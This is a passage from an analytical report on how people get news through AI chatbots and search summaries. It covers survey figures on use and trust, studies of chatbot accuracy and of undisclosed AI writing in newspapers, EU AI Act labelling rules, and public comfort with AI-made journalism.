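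The effect varies by website. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) found that AI Overviews reduced traffic to Wikipedia, while other research it cites showed more activity on the discussion site Reddit. Google's summaries often cite Reddit, which has a data-sharing agreement with the company, even for searches where it would not rank near the top. News publishers have less to gain from citations, since Pew found that only about 5% of the links in AI summaries went to news sites.

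British regulators have proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen doubt that this would bring many readers back, because Google could still write a summary from other websites and show it above the publisher's link.

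## Getting news from chatbots

People have to choose to get news from a chatbot, unlike seeing an AI answer in search, and few do. Simon reports that 9% of people in the six core countries used AI for news in 2026, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

News use has tripled in two years, but the use of AI for information of any kind has grown about as fast.

| Six core countries, past week | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
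|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI to get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Used AI to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| News users as a share of information users | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| News users as a share of all weekly AI users | 17% | 18% | 18% |

The small fall from 27% to 24% is not evidence of a trend, because the published figures are rounded to whole numbers. The 3% for 2024 could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, so that year's share of information users could be anywhere from about 22% to 33%.

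Roughly a quarter of the people who get information from AI therefore also get news from it. This estimate assumes that everyone who used AI for news was also counted as using it for information. If some respondents reported using it for news but not for information, the true share is lower. The comparison of growth rates doesn't need this assumption because it uses each group's share of the public.

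News use has grown because more people get information from AI. The share of those people who use it for news has held steady at a quarter, while asking for advice has become more common among them. The steady share could hide a change, because if newcomers care less about news than the early adopters did, the early adopters must now be getting more news from AI than before. The survey can't show this because it questions different people each year.

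### The picture in 48 markets

Almost 100,000 people in 48 markets answered the institute's broader Digital News Report survey in 2026, according to the University of Oxford. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. The question covers only standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the figure excludes AI answers in search.

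Young people are again more likely to get news from chatbots. The share is 16% among under-35s and 7% among people aged 35 and over, according to Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists. Use grew fastest among people aged 25 to 34, rising by 4 percentage points.

Interest in news matters about as much as age. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 19% of people extremely interested in news get some of it from chatbots, compared with 7% of those not very interested. Use is also higher at the political extremes (16% of very left-wing people and 15% of very right-wing people), probably because these people follow the news more closely. "News lovers", the institute's name for the most intensive news consumers, make up 22% of all respondents but 38% of those who use chatbots for news.

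Chatbots have mostly become one more source for people who already read a lot of news. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. The survey shows little sign that chatbots are bringing news to people who otherwise ignore it, though a small group of that kind would be hard to detect in the data.

Use of chatbots for news doubled in Greece, to 12%, and in South Korea, to 14%. It stayed at 4% in the United Kingdom, the lowest of all 48 markets, and Press Gazette reports an unchanged 6% for the United States. It did not rise in France or Germany either. The institute finds that people take up chatbots for news mostly where they already rely on search engines, social media and news aggregators, and less where they go straight to a publisher's website or app.

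These flat results are hard to square with Simon's rise from 6% to 9%, since the United States, the United Kingdom and France make up half of his six core countries. If the American and British figures were still 6% and 4%, the other four countries would need to average

(6 × 9 − 6 − 4) / 4 = 11%

to produce his result. Argentina might well be above 11%, but it is doubtful that Denmark, France and Japan are close to it.

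Timing probably explains part of the difference. The Digital News Report interviews were under way in January 2026, and the nine-country survey began in August, after seven more months of rapid growth in AI use. The context of the questions may also matter, because the Digital News Report asks about chatbots alongside television, websites and other sources of news, while Simon's figure comes from questions about what people do with AI. Someone who asked ChatGPT to explain a trade dispute might report that as a use of AI but not think of ChatGPT as a news source.

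In August 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,153 American adults how often they got news from chatbots. Two percent said "often", 7% said "sometimes", 16% said "rarely" and 75% said "never". The share who got news from chatbots was therefore 2%, 9% or 25%, depending on whether the definition includes people who answered "sometimes" or "rarely". Fewer than 1% preferred chatbots to other sources of news.

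### What people ask chatbots to do with the news

Getting the latest news is not the most common use. In the 45 markets where the Reuters Institute asked users about particular tasks, the results were:

| Use of chatbots for news | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Asking follow-up questions | 42% |
| Getting the latest news | 35% |
| Summarising news | 34% |
| Assessing how reliable a news source is | 33% |
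| Making news easier to understand | 30% |

If about 10% of the public uses chatbots for news, and 35% of that group does so to get the latest news, then only about 3.5% of the public uses chatbots to get the latest news in a given week. Most other uses begin with a story that the person or the chatbot has already found.

Asking follow-up questions is the most common use in 33 of the 45 markets. In South Korea and Taiwan, where many people are used to news aggregators, the top use is getting the news. Summaries come first in Canada and the United Kingdom. In Austria people most often ask for news that is easier to understand, which also ranks high in Germany and Japan. Assessing sources ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, which have little press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. The institute doesn't show that these conditions cause the differences, but it makes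 sense that people who doubt their newspapers would want to check what they read.

Users' reasons fit this pattern. The most common is wanting more depth or explanation (42%), followed closely by AI being faster than other ways of getting news (39%). Others want help with complicated stories (36%), a compilation of reports from different outlets (35%) or a translation (33%). Among AI users in the nine-country survey, speed and ease came first by a clear margin. The two surveys offered different lists of reasons, which may explain part of the difference, but people trying to understand a story could well be more patient than people checking when a shop closes.

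Publishers can supply some of this. The institute suggests clearer writing, summaries, and explainers that anticipate readers' questions. But a newspaper can't easily answer every reader's own question or compile its competitors' reporting. It is also badly placed to tell people which news sources to believe, because it is one of those sources.

In the survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original reporting. The share ranged from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. It was similar among people who use search engines for news (44%) and lower among those who use social media (36%), so by this measure chatbots look no worse for publishers.

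Chatbots compare much worse with search and social media once non-users are included. In the 27 markets where the institute asked the question, 9% of people used chatbots for news. The 42% of those users who click through make up just under 4% of the public, compared with 19% for search and 17% for social media. All these numbers are self-reported, and people seem to overstate how often they click.

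Chatbot users also click for slightly different reasons. Of those who click, 51% want more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. They are more likely than either group to want to verify the news or find out about its source. This could mean that the chatbot has already given them enough detail, or that they are less sure its answer is right.

### Breaking news

In a Pew survey of 3,560 American adults in December 2025, only 1% said they typically go to a chatbot first for more information about a breaking news event (St. Aubin, 2026, *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?*).

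| Where people turn first | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred news organisation | 36% | 14% | 59% |
| Search engine | 28% | 41% | 15% |
| Social media | 19% | 31% | 6% |
| AI chatbot | 1% | 2% | Under 1% |

Young adults have largely switched from going first to a news organisation to going first to search engines and social media. Almost none go first to chatbots. When Pew asked a similar question in 2018, 54% of all adults turned first to their preferred news organisation, 15% to a search engine and 9% to social media. The answer options have changed since then, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

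Pew's 1% figure doesn't contradict higher figures for news use in general, because Pew asked only where people go first. Someone who hears about an earthquake on the radio and asks ChatGPT the next day why the region has so many uses a chatbot for news but isn't counted in the 1%. The survey is also a year old, and AI use has grown quickly since. Even if the figure had tripled, chatbots would still be far behind search engines.

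St. Aubin points out that people who use a search engine may see an AI summary. This is less likely for breaking news because, according to the Reuters Institute, Google disables AI Overviews for certain news searches, particularly those about breaking or developing stories, and shows a row of articles from publishers. A search for background on the same story can still produce an AI Overview. AI therefore plays a larger part in explaining the news than in delivering breaking news, whether people use a chatbot or Google.

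### Why the trust figures differ

In the nine-country survey, 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers, a slightly lower share than for factual questions or advice. In the Digital News Report, 44% of users, 17% of non-users and 20% of all respondents trusted chatbots' answers about news. In the United Kingdom, only 6% of the public trusts them, again the lowest figure in the survey.

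The gap between 20% and 44% comes from who answered. "Users" here must mean people who use chatbots for news, as a quick check shows. If they are 10% of the public and everyone else is a non-user, overall trust should be

0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% = 19.7%,

which matches the published 20%. If "users" meant everyone who uses a chatbot for any purpose, they would be a much larger group and the overall figure would be well above 20%. The non-users therefore include many people who use ChatGPT regularly but not for news. Some of them may avoid it for news because they don't trust it.

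This doesn't explain the gap between 44% and 72%, because both figures describe people who use AI for news. Chance can't explain it either. If about 9% of the 18,000 people in the nine-country survey used AI for news, the 72% is based on about 1,600 answers, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2 points. The choice of countries doesn't explain much of the gap either. The Reuters Institute finds that trust in chatbots for news is higher in markets where more people use them for it, and use tends to be low in Europe and the United States, so a survey of nine mostly Western countries should, if anything, find less trust.

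The most likely explanation is the wording of the questions. Simon's figure covers the answers people got when they used AI for news, while the Digital News Report covers news from chatbots in general. A person may trust a summary of a budget speech that they asked for but hesitate to trust everything chatbots say about the news. Similarly, only 37% of people trust most news most of the time, but the Reuters Institute finds that trust in the most widely used news brands is holding up better than trust in news overall.

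Among the public as a whole, 20% trust news from chatbots, slightly fewer than the 22% who trust news on social media and far fewer than the 37% who trust news in general. The 44% figure covers only people who chose to use chatbots for news, so it does not show that people trust chatbots more than journalists.

Many of the 80% who don't say they trust AI may have no opinion, rather than distrust it. Most of the public has never asked a chatbot about the news, and Simon notes that many people have no clear or strong view on whether AI output is trustworthy.

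People who know more about AI seem to trust it slightly less. According to fg-zettelkasten, the 2026 survey tested respondents' knowledge of AI with 52 true-or-false statements, showing each person only some of them. People who scored higher had heard of more AI systems. Among people with similar awareness, however, higher scorers used and trusted AI slightly less, mainly because they knew more about its limitations. The differences are small and don't show that teaching people about AI would lower their trust, but they give some reason to ask how good chatbots' answers are.

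### How accurate the answers are

The largest body of evidence comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about news in 14 languages. Professional journalists evaluated more than 3,000 responses, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

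The EBU found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI assistants' responses, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, appeared in 31% of responses. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%.

At least 25% of the responses had a significant problem but no major accuracy problem. These make up more than half of the 45% with a significant problem, and their problem was most often sourcing. The claim in some headlines that AI misrepresents the news 45% of the time is therefore too strong. Crediting the wrong broadcaster for accurate facts is serious for the broadcaster, but it misleads the reader less than a made-up detail does.

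A major accuracy problem in one out of five responses is still a high rate. If each answer independently had that risk, someone who asked five news questions would have a 67% chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.8⁵). Many of the 72% who trust what AI tells them about the news would have trusted the systems in this study too much.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, largely because of poor sourcing. If the journalists assessed equal numbers of responses from each of the four systems, the overall rate of 45% means the other three averaged about 35%. A survey question about trust in "AI" covers all four systems together, despite this difference.

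The study has some weaknesses as a guide to whether people should trust chatbots. The judges worked for news organisations, which have an interest in how AI companies use their reporting. In their report, the EBU and BBC call for publishers to have more control over that use. The journalists are well qualified to spot errors in news, and this interest doesn't make their judgements wrong, but deciding whether a problem is "significant" leaves room for opinion. The headline figures also lack a benchmark, such as how often an ordinary search or a few minutes on social media would leave the same person misinformed.

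The results are also old by the standards of AI. The study found some improvement over the BBC's first test, published only eight months earlier, and companies have released newer models since. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not seem to have published a 2026 round yet.

A newer test, which does compare chatbots with search engines, gives a more favourable picture. In August 2026 the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above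 search results did worse than the chatbots.

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives an example. In June, Russia shelled a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot caught the falsehood. A chatbot can reject the premise of such a question before it answers. The question is harder for a traditional search engine because it looks for pages that match the words, and some of the best matches may repeat the lie.

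The two tests measure different skills, so their results don't contradict each other. NPR and NewsGuard checked whether a system would accept a known falsehood, often one that journalists or fact-checkers had already exposed. The EBU and BBC checked whether answers to news questions were accurate and properly sourced. A chatbot could refuse to blame Ukraine for the attack and still get the date wrong or credit the report to the wrong newspaper. Better models may also explain some of the improvement, but only repeating the earlier study could show how much. Thirty questions on propaganda from three countries are too few to establish how chatbots handle a local election or a change in tax rules.

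Neither test shows whether a particular answer is right. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun publishing results from its own AI benchmark, and the title of the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, points to the further difficulty that a chatbot's answers can change from one day to the next. Finding one answer correct is therefore less of a guide to the next one than people might think.

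This matters most for the third of users who ask chatbots how reliable a news source is. The EBU and BBC found that sourcing was the most common weakness. Crediting a report correctly is a different task from judging a newspaper's reliability, so the study doesn't show that chatbots judge reliability badly. But a chatbot that attributes a claim to the wrong outlet can lead a careful reader to check the wrong source.

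## AI labels and AI features on news sites

News publishers label some articles as AI-made and offer AI summaries, chatbots and other features on their sites. Simon reports that, on average across the nine countries, 24% of respondents had seen an AI label in the past week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of the news. According to fg-zettelkasten, 49% had come across an AI feature on a news site or app.

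The 24% is the share of people who remember seeing a label. It doesn't measure how much news carries one, because someone who saw one label counts the same as someone who saw fifty. It also doesn't measure how much of their news publishers produce with AI. If every newspaper in a country used AI without disclosing it, the accurate figure for that country would be 0%.

Labels and summaries can't account for all of the 49%. At most 44% of respondents saw either one, assuming no one saw both, so at least 5% must have come across only other features. If the 49% doesn't count labels as a feature, at least 29% came across a feature other than a summary.

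### Features other than labels

The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* shows what these other features might be. That year's survey asked which of four features people had come across on a news site or app in the past week, even if they hadn't used them. On average, 19% had seen an AI summary at the top of an article, 16% a chatbot that answers questions about the news, 14% an AI audio version of an article and 11% an AI video version. The Financial Times, for example, has a chatbot called Ask FT. Many of the most popular outlets had introduced none of these features, and 60% of respondents had seen none of them.

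| 2025 | Saw at least one of the four features | Saw an AI summary | See AI labels daily | Always or often suspect unlabelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 56% | 21% | 32% | 30% |
| Japan | 50% | 24% | 33% | 12% |
| United States | 45% | 24% | 16% | 17% |
| France | 38% | 16% | 16% | 12% |
| Denmark | 27% | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 24% | 15% | 6% | 8% |
| Six-country average | 40% | 19% | 19% | 15% |

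The share who saw at least one AI feature seems to have risen from 40% to 49%, while the share who saw a summary hardly changed. Perhaps chatbots and audio versions spread faster than summaries. But the 2026 survey may also have asked about more features, which would raise the share even if news sites had stayed the same.

The change of countries could be hiding growth in summaries. Denmark and the UK had the lowest figures in 2025, and Australia, Finland and Norway may well resemble them. If the three newcomers averaged 13% in 2026, the six core countries would need to average

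(9 × 20 − 3 × 13) / 6 = 23.5%

to produce the published 20%. That would be a rise of more than 4 points since 2025.

### Why 28% and 24% may not show a fall

In 2025, 19% of respondents said they saw AI labels daily and another 9% said weekly, for a total of 28% at least once a week. The 2026 figure is 24%, but the drop may not reflect a real decline, because the question and the set of countries were different.

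The 2025 question asked how often people see labels or disclaimers indicating that a news story was made entirely or partly with AI. It was about their habits. The 2026 figure, as Simon describes it, is about a particular week, and someone who usually sees a label once a week may have seen none in the past seven days. This probably makes only a small difference. Besides the 28%, a further 10% said in 2025 that they saw labels monthly. If labels reach people at random, someone who sees one a week on average has a 63% chance of seeing at least one in a given week, and someone who sees one a month has a chance of about 21%. Assuming that daily viewers always see one, the 2025 answers would translate into

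19 + 0.63 × 9 + 0.21 × 10 ≈ 27%

for a single week.

The answer format may matter more. In 2025 people chose from a scale of frequencies, which encourages those who vaguely remember a label to guess. Simon reports labels together with AI summaries, which suggests that in 2026 the two were items in a list of things people might have seen. People tend to tick fewer items in a list than they would say yes to if asked about each separately.

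The new countries could account for the whole difference on their own. Suppose the share in the six core countries was still 28% in 2026. Australia, Finland and Norway would then need to average

(9 × 24 − 6 × 28) / 3 = 16%

to bring the nine-country figure down to 24%. In 2025, 6% of people in the UK and 12% in Denmark saw labels daily. If about 9% more in each country saw them weekly, as in the average, their totals would be about 15% and 21%. An average of 16% for the newcomers would therefore be unremarkable.

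The two figures are compatible with a fall, no change or a modest rise. In both, seeing labels is a minority experience. In 2025, 77% of respondents used news daily, so at most about a quarter of daily news users saw labels every day.

### Why someone might not remember a label

People may report seeing no AI label for several reasons. Their newspaper may not use AI in its articles, or may use it without disclosing it. It may disclose its use of AI where few people look, such as at the foot of a long article or on a separate page about editorial policy. Or the reader may have seen the label and forgotten it before taking the survey.

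People give the same answer in all four cases, but the remedies differ. A newspaper that hides its use of AI needs a different policy, one whose label is hard to notice needs a better design, and one that doesn't use AI has nothing to fix.

The 2025 results suggest that people often fail to notice AI labels or forget having seen them. When the institute asked how often people saw labels, 28% said they didn't know, the same share that said they saw them at least weekly. The institute cautions that labels can be hard to spot.

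To find out how often newspapers use AI without mentioning it, researchers have to examine the articles.

### Undisclosed AI use in American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text and classifies the text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed, meaning that some passages look human-written and others look AI-generated.

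Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. The researchers can't tell how AI was used in the mixed articles. A reporter may have asked it to polish a few paragraphs or to write half the story.

The most serious error a detector can make here is a false positive, where it attributes human writing to AI. Pangram estimates its false-positive rate on news at 0.001%, and an outside evaluation put it at 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also tested Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared, and it flagged five of them, or 0.10%. At that rate, it would have flagged only about 190 of the 186,507 newspaper articles if humans had written them all, but it flagged 17,059.

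The opinion articles came from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, so they may be a poor guide to errors on the formulaic prose of a small-town weather report. But the false-positive rate would have to be more than forty times higher to explain even half of the flagged articles. Pangram's staff are among the paper's co-authors, which is a reason to want a second opinion. The researchers got one by running 1,000 articles through a competing detector, GPTZero. It agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of the articles that Pangram considered human and on 78.4% of those it considered AI-generated. If the same rates held for all the newspaper articles, GPTZero would flag

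0.784 × 9.1% + 0.016 × 90.9% ≈ 8.6%

of them. The detectors would disagree about many individual articles but hardly at all about the total.

AI use varied by newspaper size, topic and owner. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, but only 1.7% in larger ones. It flagged 27.7% of weather articles, 16.1% of science and technology articles, and 4.3% of articles on conflict and war. Rates were above 15% at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media and below 1% at Hearst. Because the larger newspapers have more readers, AI's share of what Americans read is probably well below 9%.

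Pangram detected AI writing in 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, compared with 8% of those in English. Machine translation probably doesn't explain the high rate. When the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran them through Pangram again, translation was much more likely to hide AI writing than to make human writing look AI-generated.

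Large newspapers use AI more in their opinion pages than in their news coverage. At the three national papers, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion articles in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Most of the flagged writers were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists, while veteran columnists were rarely flagged. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports similar findings from its own analysis, and Semafor has published the code. Editors can't label an article if they don't know that a guest writer used AI. Reporters have the same problem with their sources. In one article that Pangram classified as human-written, the researchers noticed a quotation that appeared to come from AI, probably because the person quoted had used it to write a statement.

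Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that banned it, and 186 had none. Publishers have some reason not to disclose AI use, since readers tend to find a story less credible when they learn that AI wrote it.

The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated and 100 that it had classified as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the articles classified as AI-generated and 5% of the others. These rates are rough because the samples are small, but the gap is much too large to be chance. It also suggests that no one thoroughly checked many of the AI-written articles before publication.

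The survey's label figures look surprisingly high compared with the audit's findings. If 9.1% of articles involve AI and 3.5% of those disclose it, then about one article in 300 carries a disclosure. Someone who read 50 newspaper articles a week would have roughly a 15% chance of seeing a disclosure in a given week. Yet 16% of Americans said in 2025 that they saw AI labels every day.

This must be partly because people see labels outside newspaper articles, for example on images, videos and AI summaries. The researchers' sample may also understate disclosure, because it includes only one article per newspaper. The chain Advance Publications, for example, uses AI for most of its weather coverage and discloses this, but its many labelled weather reports have little weight in such a sample. Some respondents were probably also mistaken, and may have remembered a story about AI as one made with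 AI.

The 9% figure is more than a year old. AI News Audit (2025), the project's website, has since added articles published up to 12 June 2026 and re-scored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram. AI use in newspapers has probably grown, since AI's share of opinion articles at the three national papers rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025.

### How many people suspect unlabelled AI

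In 2025, about 15% of respondents said they always or often came across unlabeled news stories that they suspected were at least partly made by AI. The Reuters Institute calls this a relatively fringe view, but it also found that most people suspect this at least some of the time.

In the United States, 17% of respondents always or often suspect that the news they read was written with AI, and the audit suggests that this suspicion is reasonable. Someone who reads ten articles a week from newspapers with the average rate of AI use has a 61% chance each week of reading at least one that Pangram would flag (1 − 0.909¹⁰). For a reader of the largest newspapers, the chance is about 16%. Suspicious readers may still pick the wrong articles, because people rarely recognise AI writing without practice.

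The six countries show no clear sign that suspicion is lower where labels are common. Japan and Argentina have almost the same share of people who see labels daily, but 30% of Argentines often suspect unlabelled AI, compared with 12% of Japanese people. British people see the fewest labels and are among the least suspicious. Labels may reassure some readers that unlabelled stories are human work and alert others to the possibility that AI is everywhere, but six national averages are too few to separate the two effects.

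### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required some AI labels since 2 August 2026. Two of the article's duties affect news.

The first duty falls on providers, the companies that develop AI systems. They must mark the text, images, sound and video their systems generate so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Readers don't normally see these marks. The second duty falls on deployers, the people and organisations that use the systems. They must visibly label deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, audio or video. They must also label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*.

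A news article about a budget or an election is clearly this kind of text. But Article 50 exempts text that has gone through human review or editorial control, provided that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article without a label if its editor reads it, approves it and answers for it, but a website that publishes AI articles without anyone reading them first must label them.

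Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that an article written entirely by AI can appear with no label, while Claude puts its hidden mark even on text it has only proofread, which the law doesn't require. The rules differ because marks are meant to help software trace AI output and labels are meant to inform readers. Still, readers mostly can't rely on the law to find out when AI wrote their newspaper.

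Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026) calls transparency the most consequential change for journalism because it is now a legal duty. This is true of deepfakes, which the editorial exception doesn't cover. A newspaper that uses AI to make a realistic picture of a real politician must label it, even if an editor has checked it carefully. For text, a newsroom with working editors has little to change. Montti's *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions* (2026) lists four exemptions from the duty to label, but the editorial exception is enough for most publishers.

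The exception rests on the idea that an accountable editor protects readers as well as a label would. Whether it does depends on how seriously the editor takes the review, and only a third of people in the 2025 survey thought journalists regularly check what AI produces. If the error rates that Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers also occur in Europe, some publishers may struggle to show that they did any real review.

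The AI Omnibus amendments changed the timetable for providers but left the publishers' duty in place. Providers had until 2 December to start marking the output of AI systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice explain how to comply. The Commission published the guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began, as William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* notes. They aren't binding, according to the law firm CMS, but national authorities will use them as their main reference. The code, published on 10 June, has a section on labelling deepfakes and text, according to Reed Smith. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, warns that companies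 that don't sign the code may face closer scrutiny.

Stephenson Harwood explains that a compulsory label must be clear and must appear no later than when people first encounter the content. A notice at the foot of a long article would seem to come too late. If publishers follow the rule, these labels should be easier to notice and remember.

Of the nine countries in the survey, Denmark, Finland and France are in the EU, so the Act applies there directly. Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends much EU law to its members. The Act binds Norway only once the EEA's members have added it to the EEA agreement and Norway has put it into national law. Argentina, Australia, Japan, the UK and the US are outside both the EU and the EEA. The Act can still cover organisations based elsewhere if people in the EU use their AI systems' output, so a British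 or American news site with many French readers may need to take it into account.

The law can hardly have affected the 24%, because the interviews began only 12 days after the duty to label took effect. Its effect on later surveys may be hard to see in the nine-country average. If the share who remember a label rose by 15 points in Denmark, Finland and France and stayed the same elsewhere, the average would rise by only 5 points. Comparing those three countries with the others would be a better test.

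## How comfortable people are with news made by AI

Labels tell readers that AI helped to make the news. Whether readers mind is a separate matter, and the Reuters Institute has put the same question about it to people since 2024. The question opens "In general, how comfortable or uncomfortable are you with using news produced", and respondents then rate four ways of making it:

- by AI alone ("entirely by AI")
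- by AI for the most part, while a person supervises ("mostly by AI with some human oversight")
- by a journalist who uses AI for part of the work ("mostly by a human journalist with some help from AI")
- by a journalist without AI ("entirely by a human journalist")

Simon and colleagues count people as comfortable if they answer "very" or "somewhat" comfortable. The other options are very or somewhat uncomfortable, neither comfortable nor uncomfortable, and don't know. The comfort gap is the difference between the share comfortable with news made entirely by humans and the share comfortable with news made entirely by AI.

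| Share comfortable with news made | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 14% | 12% | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with human oversight | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| Mostly by a human, with some AI help | 41% | 43% | – |
| Entirely by a human | 58% | 62% | 67% |
| Comfort gap | 44 points | 50 points | 55 points |

The 2024 results come from Fletcher and Nielsen (2024). For 2026, Abu-Fadel and fg-zettelkasten give figures for three of the four cases, and only fg-zettelkasten gives the 67% figure.

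Human oversight makes people only a little more comfortable with news made by AI. In 2025, adding a human supervisor to AI's work raised comfort by 9 points, while having a human do most of the work raised it by another 22. People seem to care more about who does the work than about who checks it. They may also doubt newsrooms' frequent promise to keep a "human in the loop", since only a third of them think journalists regularly check what AI produces.

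In 2025, people's comfort with news made by a human journalist was 19 points lower when the journalist had some help from AI than when they had none.

### Why the gap has grown

The gap between people's comfort with human-made news and their comfort with fully AI-made news grew by 11 points in two years. Comfort with human-made news rose by 9 points, while comfort with fully AI-made news fell by 2, a difference the institute's researchers treat as too small to mean anything. People were already wary of AI-made news in 2024 and have not become meaningfully more so.

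It isn't clear why. In 2024 people may have read "entirely by a human journalist" as a description of ordinary news. As they hear more about AI-written articles, they may have started to read it as a sign of quality.

Part of the latest rise may also come from the three countries that joined in 2026, if the 67% is a nine-country average. But they are unlikely to account for all of it. If comfort with human-made news had stayed at 62% in the six core countries, the newcomers would need to average

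(9 × 67 − 6 × 62) / 3 = 77%.

*Flest betaler for KI i Norge* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026), in the Norwegian journalists' magazine Journalisten, reports that Norway's figure is only 66%. For the added countries to account for the whole increase, Australia and Finland would therefore have to average more than 80%. More plausibly, the increase comes partly from the added countries and partly from a real rise in the core countries. If Australia and Finland averaged 72%, the core countries would have risen to between 65% and 66%, and the true increase would be about 3 or 4 points instead of 5.

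### What the low figures do not say

Since 67% of respondents are comfortable with human-made news and 12% with fully AI-made news, at least 55% are comfortable with the first but not the second. That share is exactly 55% if everyone in the 12% also accepts human-made news, and 67% if none of them do. The 55-point gap does not measure how many people prefer human journalism, because respondents rate each case separately and can be comfortable with all four.

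67% of people said they were comfortable with news made entirely by a human journalist, which makes 67% a better benchmark for AI than 100%. Some of those who are not comfortable with AI-made news may not be comfortable with news in general.

Not all of the other 88% are opposed to AI-made news. Fletcher and Nielsen found in 2024 that between a quarter and a third of respondents had no clear view on the general comfort questions, answering either "neither" or "don't know". Between 53% and 61% were uncomfortable with news made entirely by AI, and between 46% and 54% with news made mostly by AI under human oversight, compared with 9% to 17% for news made entirely by humans.

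The institute's larger Digital News Report gives similar results for two of the countries. In its 2024 survey, 52% of Americans and 63% of British people were uncomfortable with news made mostly by AI, according to the broadcasting trade organisation IBC.

Most Norwegians are probably not strongly against news made entirely by AI, even though only 14% are comfortable with it. Digi.no's *Nordmenn har stor betalingsvilje for KI-tjenester* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, puts the share who are *very* uncomfortable with such news at 39% among those who know most about AI and 20% among those who know least. The national figure probably lies between the two.

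The headline 12% also applies to an extreme case. Fletcher and Nielsen noted in 2024 that few newsrooms let AI do a task with no human involved. Most publishers that use AI would place themselves in the second or third case, with which two to four times as many people are comfortable.

### Which tasks people accept

In 2025 Simon and colleagues also asked about twelve newsroom tasks, each done mostly by AI with some human oversight. They then asked how often people think the news media already work this way.

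| Task done mostly by AI | Comfortable | Think the media do this always or often |
|---|---|---|
| Editing spelling and grammar | 55% | 51% |
| Translation | 53% | 49% |
| Making charts and infographics | 47% | 44% |
| Data analysis | 45% | 46% |
| Writing a headline | 41% | 37% |
| Turning text into audio or video, or the reverse | 39% | 35% |
| Researching a story | 38% | 38% |
| Creating a generic illustration | 35% | 36% |
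| Writing the text of an article | 33% | 34% |
| Rewriting an article for different audiences | 30% | 33% |
| Creating a realistic image when no photo exists | 26% | 32% |
| Creating an artificial presenter or author | 19% | 20% |

People are most comfortable when AI works on something a journalist has already produced and doesn't change its substance. They are least comfortable when AI invents something that looks real, such as a news presenter or a photograph of an event. Fletcher and Nielsen give an existing example of an artificial author, Klara Indernach, whose name the German newspaper Express puts on articles it produces with the help of AI.

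The two columns follow each other closely, which Simon and colleagues consider a positive finding because it means people mostly think journalists use AI in ways they accept. Perceived use exceeds comfort the most for realistic images, where the share who think the media regularly make them is 6 points higher than the share who are comfortable with it.

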